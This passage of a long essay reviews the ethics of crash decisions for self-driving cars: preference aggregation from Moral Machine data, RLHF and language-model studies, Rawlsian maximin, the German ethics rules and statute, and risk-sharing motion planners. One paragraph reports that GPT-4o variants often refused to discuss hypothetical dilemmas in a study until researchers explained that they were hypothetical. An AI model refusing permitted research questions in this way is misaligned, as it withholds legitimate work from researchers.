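Much depends on how engineers combine the weights. In an invented example, option X spares one more life than option Y, but option Y spares people who are crossing lawfully. Ana and Ben care only about the extra life, and Carla cares only about lawfulness.

| Voter | Weight on an extra life | Weight on lawfulness | Score for X | Score for Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
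| Ana | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | X |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | X |
| Carla | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | Y |
| Average of the weights | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 1.67 | Y |

If the three people vote, X wins by two to one, but if an engineer averages their weights and gives the car the result, the car chooses Y. The results differ because averaging, unlike voting, takes into account how large each person's weights are, and Carla's 5 outweighs the other two together. Any weight above 2 from her would have led the car to choose Y.

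Some people would defend the second result because a majority vote ignores how much each person cares, which matters if Carla cares enormously about lawfulness and the others only slightly prefer the extra life. But the website recorded only clicks, and in a model fitted to clicks a large weight mostly means that a person chose consistently. Carla might hold a deep conviction, or she might have decided to follow the traffic signals and click through quickly. If all her answers favour the lawful side, a larger weight always fits them slightly better, so the estimate would grow without limit unless the statistician restrained it. The 5 could therefore partly reflect a technical setting that somebody chose for other reasons.

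In a study of kidney donation, Freedman and colleagues asked 289 people to compare types of patient and used the resulting weights to break ties between possible matches. Commenting on this study, Noothigattu and colleagues observe that if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, the young patient is not necessarily worth nine times as much to society.

One possible repair is to rescale everybody's weights to add up to 1. Carla's become (0, 1), the average becomes (0.67, 0.33), and X wins again. But the result then depends on how the programmers record the facts. The table records lawfulness as yes or no, whereas Kim and colleagues record the number of people crossing on red. Suppose Y spares three lawful pedestrians and the program counts them. Carla's rescaled weight on lawfulness is still 1, because she cares about nothing else, so the average is still 0.33. Y now scores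 three times that, or about 1, and beats X.

The theorem about voting rules doesn't help here. Under the Thurstone–Mosteller model, Ana and Ben would each choose X 84% of the time and Carla would almost always choose Y. If each voter's model were counted separately, Y would get about 44% of the vote on average and lose. The averaged model puts Y one point ahead, which gives it 84% of the vote, and every rule that the theorem covers then elects Y. The rules all give the same result because the averaging has already removed the disagreement between the voters.

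An engineer could skip the averaging and let the individual models, or a representative sample of them, vote on each dilemma. This would respect the majority in the example, but it would give up the theorems' guarantees, since the rules could again disagree when there are more than two options. It would also let a barely interested majority outvote a minority with a great deal at stake. Either way, the engineer makes a choice that the public's answers do not determine. The same choice would arise in other fields. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), which builds on the voting-based system, mentions kidney exchanges and assistance to judges as possible uses.

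### Countries as voters

Some of the difficulty comes from insisting on one winner. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (September 2026), Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues ask which options a society should accept at all, and leave the final choice among them for later. They would rule out an option if too few people approve of it, if it imposes too much on a minority, or if a clearly better option exists.

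To protect minorities, the researchers adapt an idea called the veto core. A group can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and rank it low enough, where how low depends on the group's size. For example, 34 of 137 countries are about a quarter of the voters, so they could block a policy if they all disapproved of it and all ranked it below the same three-quarters of the alternatives. In a second version, which the researchers favour, the group's power also depends on how many voters approve of the option. If the other 103 countries all approved, the 34 could block policies in roughly the bottom third of their rankings.

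Dong and colleagues used Moral Machine data in one of their five tests. They fitted 24 weights to the answers from each of 137 countries and treated each country as one voter. The candidates were 100 policies, each a random list of 24 weights. They counted a country as approving either the 20%, 30% or 40% of policies that scored highest on its weights, or the policies that agreed with it on most of the dilemmas about which it had strong opinions. They ran 60 simulated elections in all.

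The first version of the veto core was too permissive. In all 60 Moral Machine elections, it accepted at least one policy that fewer than half the countries approved. Simple majority approval never accepted a policy in these elections that a minority could have blocked under that version, although it did so in 37 of 60 elections based on a kidney-allocation survey. Its weakness in the Moral Machine elections was that it accepted an average of 27 policies that some country rejected, even though every election included at least one that all 137 countries approved. When Dong and colleagues added their test for clearly better options to the second veto rule, only the unanimously approved policies remained.

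The researchers derived the approvals from fitted weights and set the cut-offs themselves. No government or respondent approved anything, so the result is not evidence that the world agrees on a policy for self-driving cars. The researchers also kept any country with enough data whose fitted model matched at least half of its recorded choices, though random guessing would match half on average. A larger problem is that fitting one set of weights per country combines its citizens' preferences before the vote, so the veto protects a country with unusual preferences but not people with unusual preferences in an ordinary country.

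### Learning from two raters

Another approach is to train the decision program directly on people's judgments. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this in August in *The Ethical Decision Head*. Their program takes over when braking cannot prevent a collision, and either stays on course, swerves left or swerves right. They trained it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers also use on chatbots. People compare two behaviours and pick the better one, and a reward model learns to predict their picks. Training then adjusts the program so that its behaviour earns a higher predicted reward.

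The team wrote 200 scenarios, using 160 to train the program and 40 to test it. They graded its answers against a codebook with a utilitarian and a Kantian version. The utilitarian answer is whichever action kills or injures the fewest pedestrians. The Kantian answer is always to stay on course, which the team bases on Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may use a person merely as a means. A program could therefore get a perfect Kantian score while ignoring the scenario, and the researchers present the Kantian half of the experiment only as a check that their training worked.

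On the utilitarian half, the program trained with human feedback matched the codebook in 42.5% of the test scenarios. Swerving left was the correct answer in 100 of the 200 scenarios, but the program never swerved left. When the researchers removed the human feedback and trained on a hand-written reward, accuracy peaked at 90.3%, though they do not show that this peak comes from the same 40 test scenarios. They conclude that their raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the program accurately learned this preference.

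That conclusion rests on two raters, both from a college population, and Mbrice and colleagues accept that it may not extend to anyone else. The raters also judged which behaviour was more ethical, not which one hurt fewer pedestrians, so a program that learned their views perfectly could still have scored badly. But the program never swerved left, which is hard to explain as anyone's moral view unless the scenarios differed systematically between left and right. The researchers' training curves suggest that the reward model was fitting noise in the ratings, and with so little data, nobody can tell a moral preference from a training failure. The program also never controlled a car, even a simulated one. Its scenarios were lists of 40 numbers, in a format that a driving simulator could supply, and the paper's picture of the simulator is only an illustration.

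### Language models in place of a survey

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are trained on a great deal of writing about right and wrong, and could in principle answer dilemmas without a new survey. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) measured how closely their answers match those of the Moral Machine's visitors. He gave 75 model configurations up to 10,000 written dilemmas each and calculated the same nine AMCEs (the effect of each attribute on the chance of being spared) that Awad and colleagues had calculated for people. He measured alignment as the distance between a model's nine numbers and the human nine.

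Larger models came closer to the human figures. A model ten times the size was about 21% closer on average, and at that rate halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering also came closer, and the advantage was greater for small ones. Takemoto had to use published estimates for the sizes of commercial models, and 95% of his models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

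The human figures used in this measure come mainly from Western visitors, as Takemoto notes, and include those visitors' preference for sparing executives over homeless people. A language model that gave both an equal chance would therefore count as less aligned than one that shared the bias. A short distance means that a model's choices resemble those of the people who played the game, which doesn't establish that anyone would want a car to make the same choices.

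In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and trained models on economic theory. They produced two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, each trained on 400 artificial examples of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The "rational" version learned to maximise its own payoff. The "moral" version learned to give equal weight to its own payoff and to what it would get if everyone acted as it did.

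The researchers then gave both versions and the original model two of the surveys that Bonnefon and colleagues ran in 2015, which the researchers call the Moral Machine. In every one of 200 sessions, all three answered that sacrificing one passenger to save ten pedestrians was the moral choice. The original model already gave this answer, so the result is not evidence that the training had an effect. The models' answers differed on buying a car that minimises casualties. The moral version rated its willingness to buy at about 66 out of 100 with a relative on board and 67 with a coworker, while the rational version's ratings were 20 and 87.5. Judging by the spread of its answers, the rational version averaged 20 because it answered 100 in about one session in five and 0 in the rest.

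Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that preferences learned in games carry over to moral dilemmas. The rational version's other answers make that doubtful. A purely selfish buyer should want the car that protects its passengers at all costs, but the rational version rated its willingness to buy that car 0 with a relative on board and about 1 with a coworker. GPT-4o's earlier safety training may explain some of this. The models often refused to discuss the scenarios until the researchers added an instruction explaining that the study was hypothetical.

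None of these teams tested a system in a vehicle. Takemoto used written prompts, as did Lu and colleagues; Dong and colleagues ran elections on a computer, and the earlier preference models used recorded clicks. None of the teams names a manufacturer that has put such a rule in its cars, but one may have tried it, since research papers are a poor guide to what companies do privately.

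## Fixing the rule in advance: moral theory, official codes and owners' settings

The voting procedure, the trained raters and most of the language models are based on what people choose. Other researchers and some lawmakers think a crash rule should come from a principle somebody can justify, regardless of survey results. They disagree about who should set the rule. Some philosophers would derive it from moral theory, Germany has put part of it into a statute, and some legal scholars would leave it to the person riding in the car.

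### A rule from behind the veil

In *Ethics for Robots*, the philosopher Derek Leben (2019) argues against copying human judgment, because a program that learns from people will learn their preference for relatives and familiar faces and their indifference to anyone far away. Many people in history grew up approving of slavery or torture, and the judgments of a respected citizen of Aristotle's Macedonia would be terrible training data. An engineer therefore needs a moral theory to decide which judgments deserve copying.

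Leben's theory is that morality developed to solve the practical problem of getting self-interested creatures to cooperate. Some solutions work better than others, and he thinks people can find the best one without consulting any culture's traditions. But even if moral feelings exist because they helped people cooperate, it doesn't follow that whatever best promotes cooperation is right. Leben tells readers who doubt the connection to think of the book as "cooperation for robots" instead. A regulator might still find that useful, but it would no longer be a claim about what is morally correct.

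The solution he favours comes from John Rawls, the American political philosopher. Rawls asked what rules people would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position in society they would occupy. He argued that they would follow maximin, the principle of choosing the option whose worst-off person fares best. Leben turned this into a crash algorithm in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). For every action a, the car estimates the probability $p_i(a)$ that each person i survives. It then chooses

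$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \min_i \; p_i(a)$$

In words, it finds the lowest survival probability under each action and takes the action where that figure is highest.

*How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, describes a case in which four pedestrians stumble into the road in front of a car with one passenger. The car can brake and hit them, or swerve into a wall. The last column of the table adds up the survival probabilities to give the average number of survivors.

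| Action | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance | Lowest chance | Expected survivors out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake and stay on course | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.19 |
| Swerve into the wall | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 3.97 |

Maximin compares 0.05 with 0.01 and keeps the car on course, although swerving would save nearly three more people on average. The result would be the same with forty pedestrians. If the passenger's chance were 0.05 and the pedestrians' chance were 0.01, the car would swerve.

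Leben added a procedure for ties. The program sets the tied figures aside, compares the next lowest, and picks at random if it never finds a difference. Suppose that everyone has a 0.01 chance of surviving a collision. If the program sets aside one figure for each action, the next lowest is 0.01 for braking and 0.99 for swerving, so the car swerves and the four pedestrians probably live. But if the pedestrians' chance of surviving a collision were 0.02, there would be no tie and the car would hit them. Being slightly more likely to survive a collision would reduce their chance of living from 0.99 to 0.02. The car's software would have to estimate survival very precisely to tell the two cases apart.

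### Keeling's objection

The philosopher Geoff Keeling rejects Leben's answer in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). His argument draws on the Archimedean property, a standard assumption about rational choice. On this assumption, someone who prefers A to B and B to C will choose a gamble between A and C over B if the chance of C is small enough. People do this when they accept a tiny chance of dying on the drive to a party. Someone who applied maximin to the possible results would never go, because the worst result of driving is death and the worst result of staying at home is a dull evening.

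Suppose a woman behind the veil knows she will be one of the five people in the table and is equally likely to be any of them. If the car brakes, her chance of survival is (0.99 + 4 × 0.05) / 5, or about 24%. If it swerves, her chance is (0.01 + 4 × 0.99) / 5, or about 79%. Leben wants the rule that a self-interested person would accept from a fair starting position, and on these figures she would want the car to swerve.

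Keeling also notes that Rawls's choosers divide up primary goods, the things people want whatever else they want. Survival is one of these, but it isn't obvious that a probability of survival is one too.

Leben has two answers to people who find his verdict on the pedestrians hard to accept. He says that any rule a machine follows consistently will produce some shocking results, and that the verdict looks less shocking to someone who takes the veil seriously. The second answer is better. Rawls's veil is thick, and if it hides how many people are in each position as well as who they are, nobody behind it can work out the 24% and the 79%. But the car has counted four pedestrians, and its algorithm runs on probabilities. A defender would have to explain why the algorithm should use those probabilities but ignore the number of people.

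Maximin also raises Goodall's helmet problem again, because it protects whoever is most likely to die. Leben expects few people to give up safety precautions over this, since crash dilemmas are rare and precautions help in every other crash. This addresses the incentive to be less careful, but not Lin's complaint about targeting careful people.

### Rules 7, 8 and 9

In 2016, Germany's transport minister instead appointed a commission. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired it. Its fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, a bishop and the president of the national automobile club. The ministry (BMVI) published the commission's twenty rules in June 2017 as *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*. Many of the rules deal with liability, data and the handover of control between car and driver. Rule 5 requires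 designers to prevent dilemmas from arising, and three rules cover unavoidable crashes.

Rule 7 gives human life top priority. As far as the technology allows, a car must accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to a person. The Commission knew that damage to property could sometimes end up hurting people, for example if a collision made a road tanker spill its oil or cut off a city's electricity. It adopted the rule anyway, because engineers could implement it and it would reduce harm in most crashes.

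Rule 8 concerns a choice between one human life and another. The Commission held that such a choice depends too much on the particular situation to be standardised, or to be programmed in a way that is beyond ethical question. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may find him not culpable. The court makes that judgment afterwards, knowing the circumstances, and the Commission doubted that a programmer could turn it into an advance instruction.

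Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, which rules out the Moral Machine visitors' preference for the young. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable." The rule also forbids people who take part in creating the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who don't.

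Leben's algorithm fits badly with the ban on personal features, even though it does not use age as an input. A frail man of eighty is less likely to survive being hit than a healthy student, so maximin sends the car towards the student. The choice therefore depends on physical constitution, which rule 9 explicitly mentions, although Leben would say that the program compares risks, not kinds of people. Programmers would openly break the rule if they added quality-adjusted life years, an option Leben allows. This measure from health economics combines how long and how well a person can expect to live.

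The last part of rule 9 is hard to apply to the Commission's own example, in which a car is on a hillside road with children playing ahead and a cliff to one side. The passenger is taking part in traffic and the children are not, so the car must not sacrifice the children. But the Commission also held that nobody may require a car's user to give up his own life for others. If the car can only hit the children or go over the cliff, each principle rules out one of the two options. The Commission used the example to ask whether a programmer should make the choice at all, and did not say what the car should do.

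### The hijacked aircraft

The ban on offsetting follows a court case about hijacked aeroplanes. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed an Aviation Security Act that let the armed forces shoot down an aircraft if hijackers meant to use it as a weapon. The federal president, Horst Köhler, signed the act but urged the Federal Constitutional Court to review it, according to DW's *Court Scraps Law on Shooting Down Hijacked Planes*.

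The Court struck the power down on 15 February 2006. The Court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), explains that one reason was that the federal government had no authority to make such a rule. The reason that matters for cars, given in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, is that the power violated the right to life, read together with the guarantee of human dignity, "insofar as innocent people on board the aircraft would be affected." The Court did not object on those grounds to shooting down a plane that carried only the attackers.

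German courts test dignity with the object formula, which forbids the state to treat a person as an object. A government that shoots down a plane to protect people on the ground breaks this rule, because it disposes of the passengers' lives for the benefit of others. The keywords above the German text of BVerfG's *1 BvR 357/05* (2006) list several arguments for allowing this that the Court rejected. The Court would not presume that passengers consent to being shot down or regard them as part of the weapon, and it found no duty to die for a state whose existence is not in danger.

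The Commission adopted this reasoning but admitted that constitutional lawyers and ethicists dispute it. It described the individual as "sacrosanct" and classified any killing by a self-driving car as a wrong. The manufacturer would not automatically be liable. The Commission compared the software to an airbag that kills someone by inflating improperly. The death is still a wrong, but the maker is not liable if it took every reasonable step to reduce the danger.

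### What the statute requires of the car

In August 2017 the government adopted an action plan to put the rules into practice, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. Four years later, parliament amended the Road Traffic Act to allow self-driving cars in approved operating areas. The relevant provision is section 1e(2), number 2, which was still in force after the Act's most recent amendment in May 2026. Under the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, as the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz publishes it, a car must have an accident-avoidance system that

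- aims to avoid and reduce harm,
- takes account of the importance of different legal interests when it cannot avoid harming one or another of them, with human life as the highest priority, and
- provides for "keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale" (no further weighting by personal characteristics) when it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another.

The second item is rule 7 and the third is the opening of rule 9. The government's explanation of its bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), cites the Commission for both and bases them on the constitution's guarantees of dignity and life. According to the explanation, the law has no list of dilemmas with answers because any such list would have gaps. The drafters preferred a general framework within which programmers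 choose their parameters.

An ethical rule is now part of a vehicle's specification, like its brakes. The manufacturer has to declare in the operating manual, and to the Federal Motor Transport Authority, that the car complies, and the Authority then grants a permit. Compliance with an ethical rule is harder to check than brakes are. An inspector can look for an age variable in hand-written code, but a neural network trained on human driving might treat children and adults differently without containing anything labelled "age". According to the bill, the Authority could not yet test every technical requirement, so for a transitional period the manufacturer's declaration would be enough where no test existed.

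The statute leaves out much of rule 9. It does not mention offsetting victims, the number of people injured, or the difference between people who create traffic risks and people who don't. A car that always favoured its own passengers would not obviously break the ban on personal characteristics, since the bill's examples are age, gender and constitution, not whether someone is in the car.

### A dial for the passenger

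Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed in *The Ethical Knob* (2017) that the person in the car should choose its ethical setting. The knob runs from an altruistic setting, which puts other people's lives first, through an impartial one to an egoistic one, which puts the passengers first. The manufacturer would only have to make sure that the car follows the chosen setting.

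Letting owners choose the setting answers Millar's charge of paternalism and addresses a worry of the German Commission. In the hillside case, a person at the wheel decides whether to accept the risk of his own death. If a programmer decides for him, even correctly, somebody else has made a deeply personal choice on his behalf. However, the Commission did not propose a knob, and its rule 9 forbids sacrificing uninvolved people. An egoistic setting would let a passenger sacrifice the children on the road, who have no say in the setting.

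Letting owners choose the setting also poses a practical difficulty. The German bill's cost estimates assume that private citizens will not be keepers of self-driving cars in the foreseeable future. In a hired car, either the company picks the setting for thousands of customers, or each passenger picks one at the start of a ten-minute ride.

In *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017), Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller made the main theoretical case against free choice, arguing that it would lead to a prisoner's dilemma among road users. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose every crash dilemma sets a car's one occupant against three people outside it, and everybody is sometimes a passenger and sometimes a pedestrian. In a year, each person has a one-in-a-million chance of being the occupant in such a crash and a three-in-a-million chance of being one of the people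 outside. The table gives your own risk of death, in millionths per year.

| Your car's setting | Everyone else's cars minimise deaths | Everyone else's cars protect their occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise deaths | 1 | 4 |
| Protect the occupant | 0 | 3 |

A car set to protect you cuts your risk by one, whatever other people do. But if everyone reasons this way, everyone faces a risk of 3 when they could have had 1. No individual can fix this, since switching alone would raise your risk from 3 to 4. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should impose a single harm-minimising setting on all cars, and that even selfish people have reason to want this.

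Bonnefon and colleagues found the same pattern in their surveys, but worried that a mandate would put buyers off. Gogoll and Müller can reply that people who refuse such a car are misjudging their own interests, which may be true but would not persuade them to buy one. The argument also depends on there being crashes that set several lives against one. If every dilemma set one occupant against one pedestrian, everyone would face the same risk whether all cars protected their occupants or all sacrificed them, so there would be nothing to gain from a mandate.

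Gogoll and Müller start much as Leben does, with self-interested people looking for terms they can all accept. But they conclude that the car should harm the fewest people, while Leben concludes that it should follow maximin, and the two rules send the car in opposite directions in the case of the four pedestrians. Telling an engineer to let theory decide therefore doesn't yet settle how to program the car.

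### May the car count people?

In rule 9, the Commission forbade offsetting victims but thought that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. It distinguished this from shooting down a hijacked plane, where the state decides to kill particular people. When an engineer writes a program, nobody knows yet who will be hurt, and if the program lowers the risk to every road user equally, it was in the interest even of the person it later harms. The Commission compared this with compulsory vaccination, which injures a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

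In the table above, the mandatory setting meets this condition, lowering everyone's risk from 3 to 1, but only because everyone is equally exposed. Suppose a courier drives alone all day and seldom walks anywhere. His yearly chance of being the occupant in a crash dilemma is four in a million, and his chance of being outside the car is one in a million. His risk is therefore 1 if all cars protect their occupants, but rises to 4 if all cars minimise deaths. Minimising deaths makes most people safer, but it is not in his interest. Real road users also differ in their exposure, so a rule that minimises deaths is unlikely to lower everyone's risk equally.

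The Commission refused to infer that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, although its vaccination argument seems to support that conclusion. It added that a different decision might be right when several lives are already in immediate danger, and that it would then seem reasonable to choose the course that kills the fewest people. The members could not agree on this point and asked for further research.

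One way to reconcile these statements is to distinguish endangering someone who was safe from choosing among people already in danger. A car that mounts the pavement and kills a bystander to avoid three people in the road would be offsetting lives. A car skidding towards four people, which can steer to miss either one of them or the other three, could aim to miss the three. Foot's tram driver is harder to classify, because the man on the side track is safe until the driver turns.

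A motion planner works with probabilities, not a category of people "already in danger", and almost nobody near a moving car has zero probability of being hit. Somebody would have to decide whether a pedestrian with a 10% chance of being hit is threatened or safe, and that decision would determine whether the car may count her. The statute doesn't settle the question, because its duty to reduce harm seems to favour counting while the dignity reasoning behind it opposes counting. The bill's explanation of the provision cites rule 7 and the ban on personal features but not the ban on offsetting.

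A European Commission expert group chaired by Bonnefon tried to avoid this boundary in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020). The group doubted that regulators could prescribe exactly what a car should do in an unavoidable crash. It proposed judging a car by how it spreads risk among road users at all times, and accepting its behaviour in a dilemma if that behaviour follows from the way it spreads risk. The group's twenty recommendations are advisory. The binding European approval rules are in a separate 2022 regulation, and German law now accepts approval under it in place of a national permit.

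## Sharing out risk in ordinary driving

A self-driving car can go a long time without facing a crash dilemma, but it passes cyclists and parked cars all day. Each pass carries a small risk of hurting somebody, and the car's speed and the gap it leaves determine who bears most of that risk. The European expert group wanted regulators to start with these everyday risks. Goodall, who had posed the bus-on-the-bridge dilemma in 2014, made the same case in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016).

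### Himmelreich's crosswalk

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's main example is a car approaching a crosswalk that it can't see clearly. A human driver judges by feel how much to slow down, considering the car behind, the neighbourhood and the time of day. An engineer has to decide by how many kilometres per hour the car should slow, how far in advance, and how likely it must be that somebody will step out.

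The engineer's decision also applies to every car that runs the software. Suppose a fleet approaches crosswalks a billion times a year, and driving slightly faster adds a one in 50 million chance of a serious injury to each approach. That setting would seriously injure 20 more people a year on average. One driver with the same habit would probably never hurt anyone, so she has little reason to agonise over it, but the engineer should consider it carefully because of the number of people affected.

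Engineers who train a neural network on human driving don't have to write the numbers down, but Himmelreich thinks this creates a worse problem. Studies have found that drivers treat pedestrians differently depending on the pedestrians' age, race and income, and a network that copies drivers would copy this. Pedestrians may also change their behaviour once they know that a car will always stop for them, which would make recordings of human drivers a poor guide.

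The law can have a similar effect. American courts base damages partly on the income a victim would have earned, so a manufacturer pays more when its car kills a high earner. Himmelreich points out that a company trying to keep its liability steady would have a reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. The software could do this with only a map and no information about any individual.

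He concludes that these are political questions. Slower cars are safer but lengthen journeys, and the way cars brake and accelerate affects noise and emissions. A city might also let pedestrians cross wherever they like, now that cars can reliably yield. One person's verdict on a thought experiment can't settle such trade-offs for everyone else. In his article for the general public, Himmelreich calls extreme situations "a distraction". A supporter of surveys could accept nearly all of this and ask the public about crosswalks. The argument mainly changes the question, since people would be choosing a policy for millions of small risks rather than choosing a victim.

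### The statistical trolley problem and the bull bar

Three of the Moral Machine's creators had moved towards this position by 2019. In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan consider a car travelling between a truck and a cyclist. If it keeps further from the truck, its passengers are slightly safer and the cyclist is in slightly more danger. Nobody decides on any single trip who will die, but over hundreds of millions of trips, the car's position in the lane helps to determine how many cyclists die for every passenger who does. They call this the statistical trolley problem. In *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023) cite the paper as an admission by some of the Moral Machine's creators that trolley cases are simplified and that real traffic poses statistical problems.

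They compare this with the bull bar, a metal frame on the front of a vehicle that protects it in a collision with a large animal but makes a collision worse for a pedestrian or cyclist. A driver who fits one is not choosing to kill a particular child, but regulators could see from the physics and the injury figures that bull bars moved risk from people inside the vehicle to people outside. A 2005 European directive required bull bars to pass pedestrian-safety tests.

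The comparison is a good answer to engineers who think ethics is none of their business, because bumper design clearly is their business. It is less helpful on enforcement, because an inspector can see a bull bar in a car park, but a habit of driving 20 centimetres closer to cyclists shows up only in large amounts of driving data. An overnight software update can also introduce such a habit.

The statistical version also leaves open whom the car should favour. Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving* describes a self-driving car between a lone cyclist and a car with four occupants. Staying in the middle gives the lowest chance of any collision. Moving towards the cyclist lowers the risk to more people, but those four already have a steel body and airbags around them. To compare the two positions, an engineer needs to put numbers on the harm.

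A Google patent gave illustrative weights of 5,000 to a collision with a truck, 20,000 to a head-on crash and 100,000 to hitting a pedestrian, according to the cycling news site road.cc. With these weights, a one-in-100,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian counts the same as a one-in-5,000 chance of colliding with a truck. The weights were examples in a patent application and don't show what any Google car used on the road.

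### Estimating the risk to each person

The most detailed public attempt to build such a comparison into a motion planner comes from the Technical University of Munich. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that estimates the risk each candidate path poses to every road user. It sets aside paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, then compares the rest.

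The planner calculates the probability of a collision using a neural network that predicts where other road users will be. For each one, the network predicts a most likely path and a bell-shaped spread of other possible positions around it. The planner then calculates how likely the car's outline is to overlap with each person or vehicle at each moment.

Harm is a number from 0 to 1. The main input is how abruptly a collision would change somebody's speed, which for road user A hitting road user B is

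$$\Delta v_A = v_{\text{rel}} \cdot \frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}$$

where m is mass and $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the speed of one relative to the other, which depends on how fast each is going and on the angle at which they meet. Suppose a 1,500 kg car doing 54 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist doing 18 km/h, who weighs 90 kg with her bicycle. The cyclist's speed changes by about 34 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. The planner feeds this figure into a curve that the team fitted to American crash records, with one version for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. The result is the probability of at least a serious injury.

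Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left out age, gender and quality of life, as the German rules require, and they also left out property damage. They didn't want to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, so their scale treats every injury above the threshold alike. A death therefore counts the same as a serious injury from which the victim recovers.

The team multiplied probability by harm to get a person's risk at each moment, then took the highest value along a path as that path's risk to the person. They didn't add up the risks because the moments aren't independent; a car too close to a cyclist now will probably still be too close a tenth of a second later. The drawback is that a long, close pass can get the same score as a brief one.

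### Two ways past a cyclist

Suppose the car can pass a cyclist by staying in its lane (path 1) or by moving towards the oncoming traffic (path 2). In this invented example, path 1 exposes the cyclist to 4 units of expected harm per million passes and the car's passenger to 1. Path 2 exposes the cyclist to 2 units and the passenger to 3.5.

| Rule | Path 1 | Path 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total risk | 5 | 5.5 | Path 1 |
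| Lowest risk to the worst-off person (maximin) | 4 | 3.5 | Path 2 |
| Smallest gap between the two people (equality) | 3 | 1.5 | Path 2 |

Path 1 does the least harm overall, but the cyclist bears four-fifths of it. Path 2 does slightly more harm, shared more evenly between the two people. If the oncoming car has a driver who faces the same risks as the passenger, the totals become 6 and 9, which strengthens the case for path 1, but maximin and equality still favour path 2.

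The Munich planner doesn't pick one rule. Its cost for risk is a weighted sum:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

$J_B$ is the average risk per person, $J_E$ is the average gap between pairs of people, $J_M$ concerns the worst-off and $J_R$ is a deduction for responsibility. The weights w set how much each term counts. With only the first two terms and equal weights, path 1 comes to 2.5 + 3 = 5.5 and path 2 comes to 2.75 + 1.5 = 4.25, so the car chooses the lower total and moves over. It would stay in its lane only if the weight on average risk were more than six times the weight on equality.

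Unlike the maximin in the table, the term for the worst-off leaves out probability. It is the greatest harm that anyone would suffer in a collision, raised to a power. Suppose a collision on either path would cause the cyclist a harm of 0.8, and nobody else would fare worse. The car would hit her five times in a million passes on path 1 and two and a half times on path 2, but $J_M$ is the same for both. Moving over makes a collision less likely but no less harmful, so this term gives the car no reason to leave the cyclist more room. It does give the car a reason to slow down near her, because that would reduce the harm.

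It can also outweigh the others, since 0.8 is far larger than a risk of four in a million. Geisslinger and colleagues raise it to a power to shrink it, and in this example the power would have to be about 56 to bring 0.8 down to four in a million. Giving every principle "equal weight" therefore means little until someone has chosen the power.

### Who created the danger

The deduction for responsibility gives road users less protection from dangers they create. If the cyclist has jumped a red light and the planner counts only half of her risk, the totals for the two paths become 3 and 4.5, and the advantage of staying in the lane triples. The planner estimates responsibility from where each person could be while obeying traffic law. If a collision could happen only outside that area, it assigns that person some of the blame. Drivers get a small share just for bringing a heavy vehicle onto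 the road, and a vehicle that runs into another from behind gets more.

The team wants to discourage people from stepping out in front of a car just because they know it will stop. It admits that the planner can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life. It also keeps the discount below 100%, because at 100% the planner would give that person's share of the total no weight.

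The formula has a flaw, at least as published in 2022. $J_B$ is an average over everyone present, but $J_R$ is a sum. With three people present, $J_B$ includes one-third of the cyclist's risk, while a discount of one-half would subtract half of her risk. On those two terms alone, raising her risk would improve the car's score. Geisslinger and colleagues say their choice of weights prevents this, so they presumably meant to divide $J_R$ by the number of people too.

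Unlike the weights, the maximum acceptable risk rules paths out entirely. In the cyclist example, a limit of 3.75 on the risk to any one person rules out path 1. A limit of 3 rules out both paths, and the car waits behind the cyclist, however long that takes. When no path meets the limit, the planner ignores comfort and travel time and looks for the path with the lowest cost for risk. A crash dilemma therefore needs no separate program, as the European group had recommended.

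### Two thousand simulated scenarios

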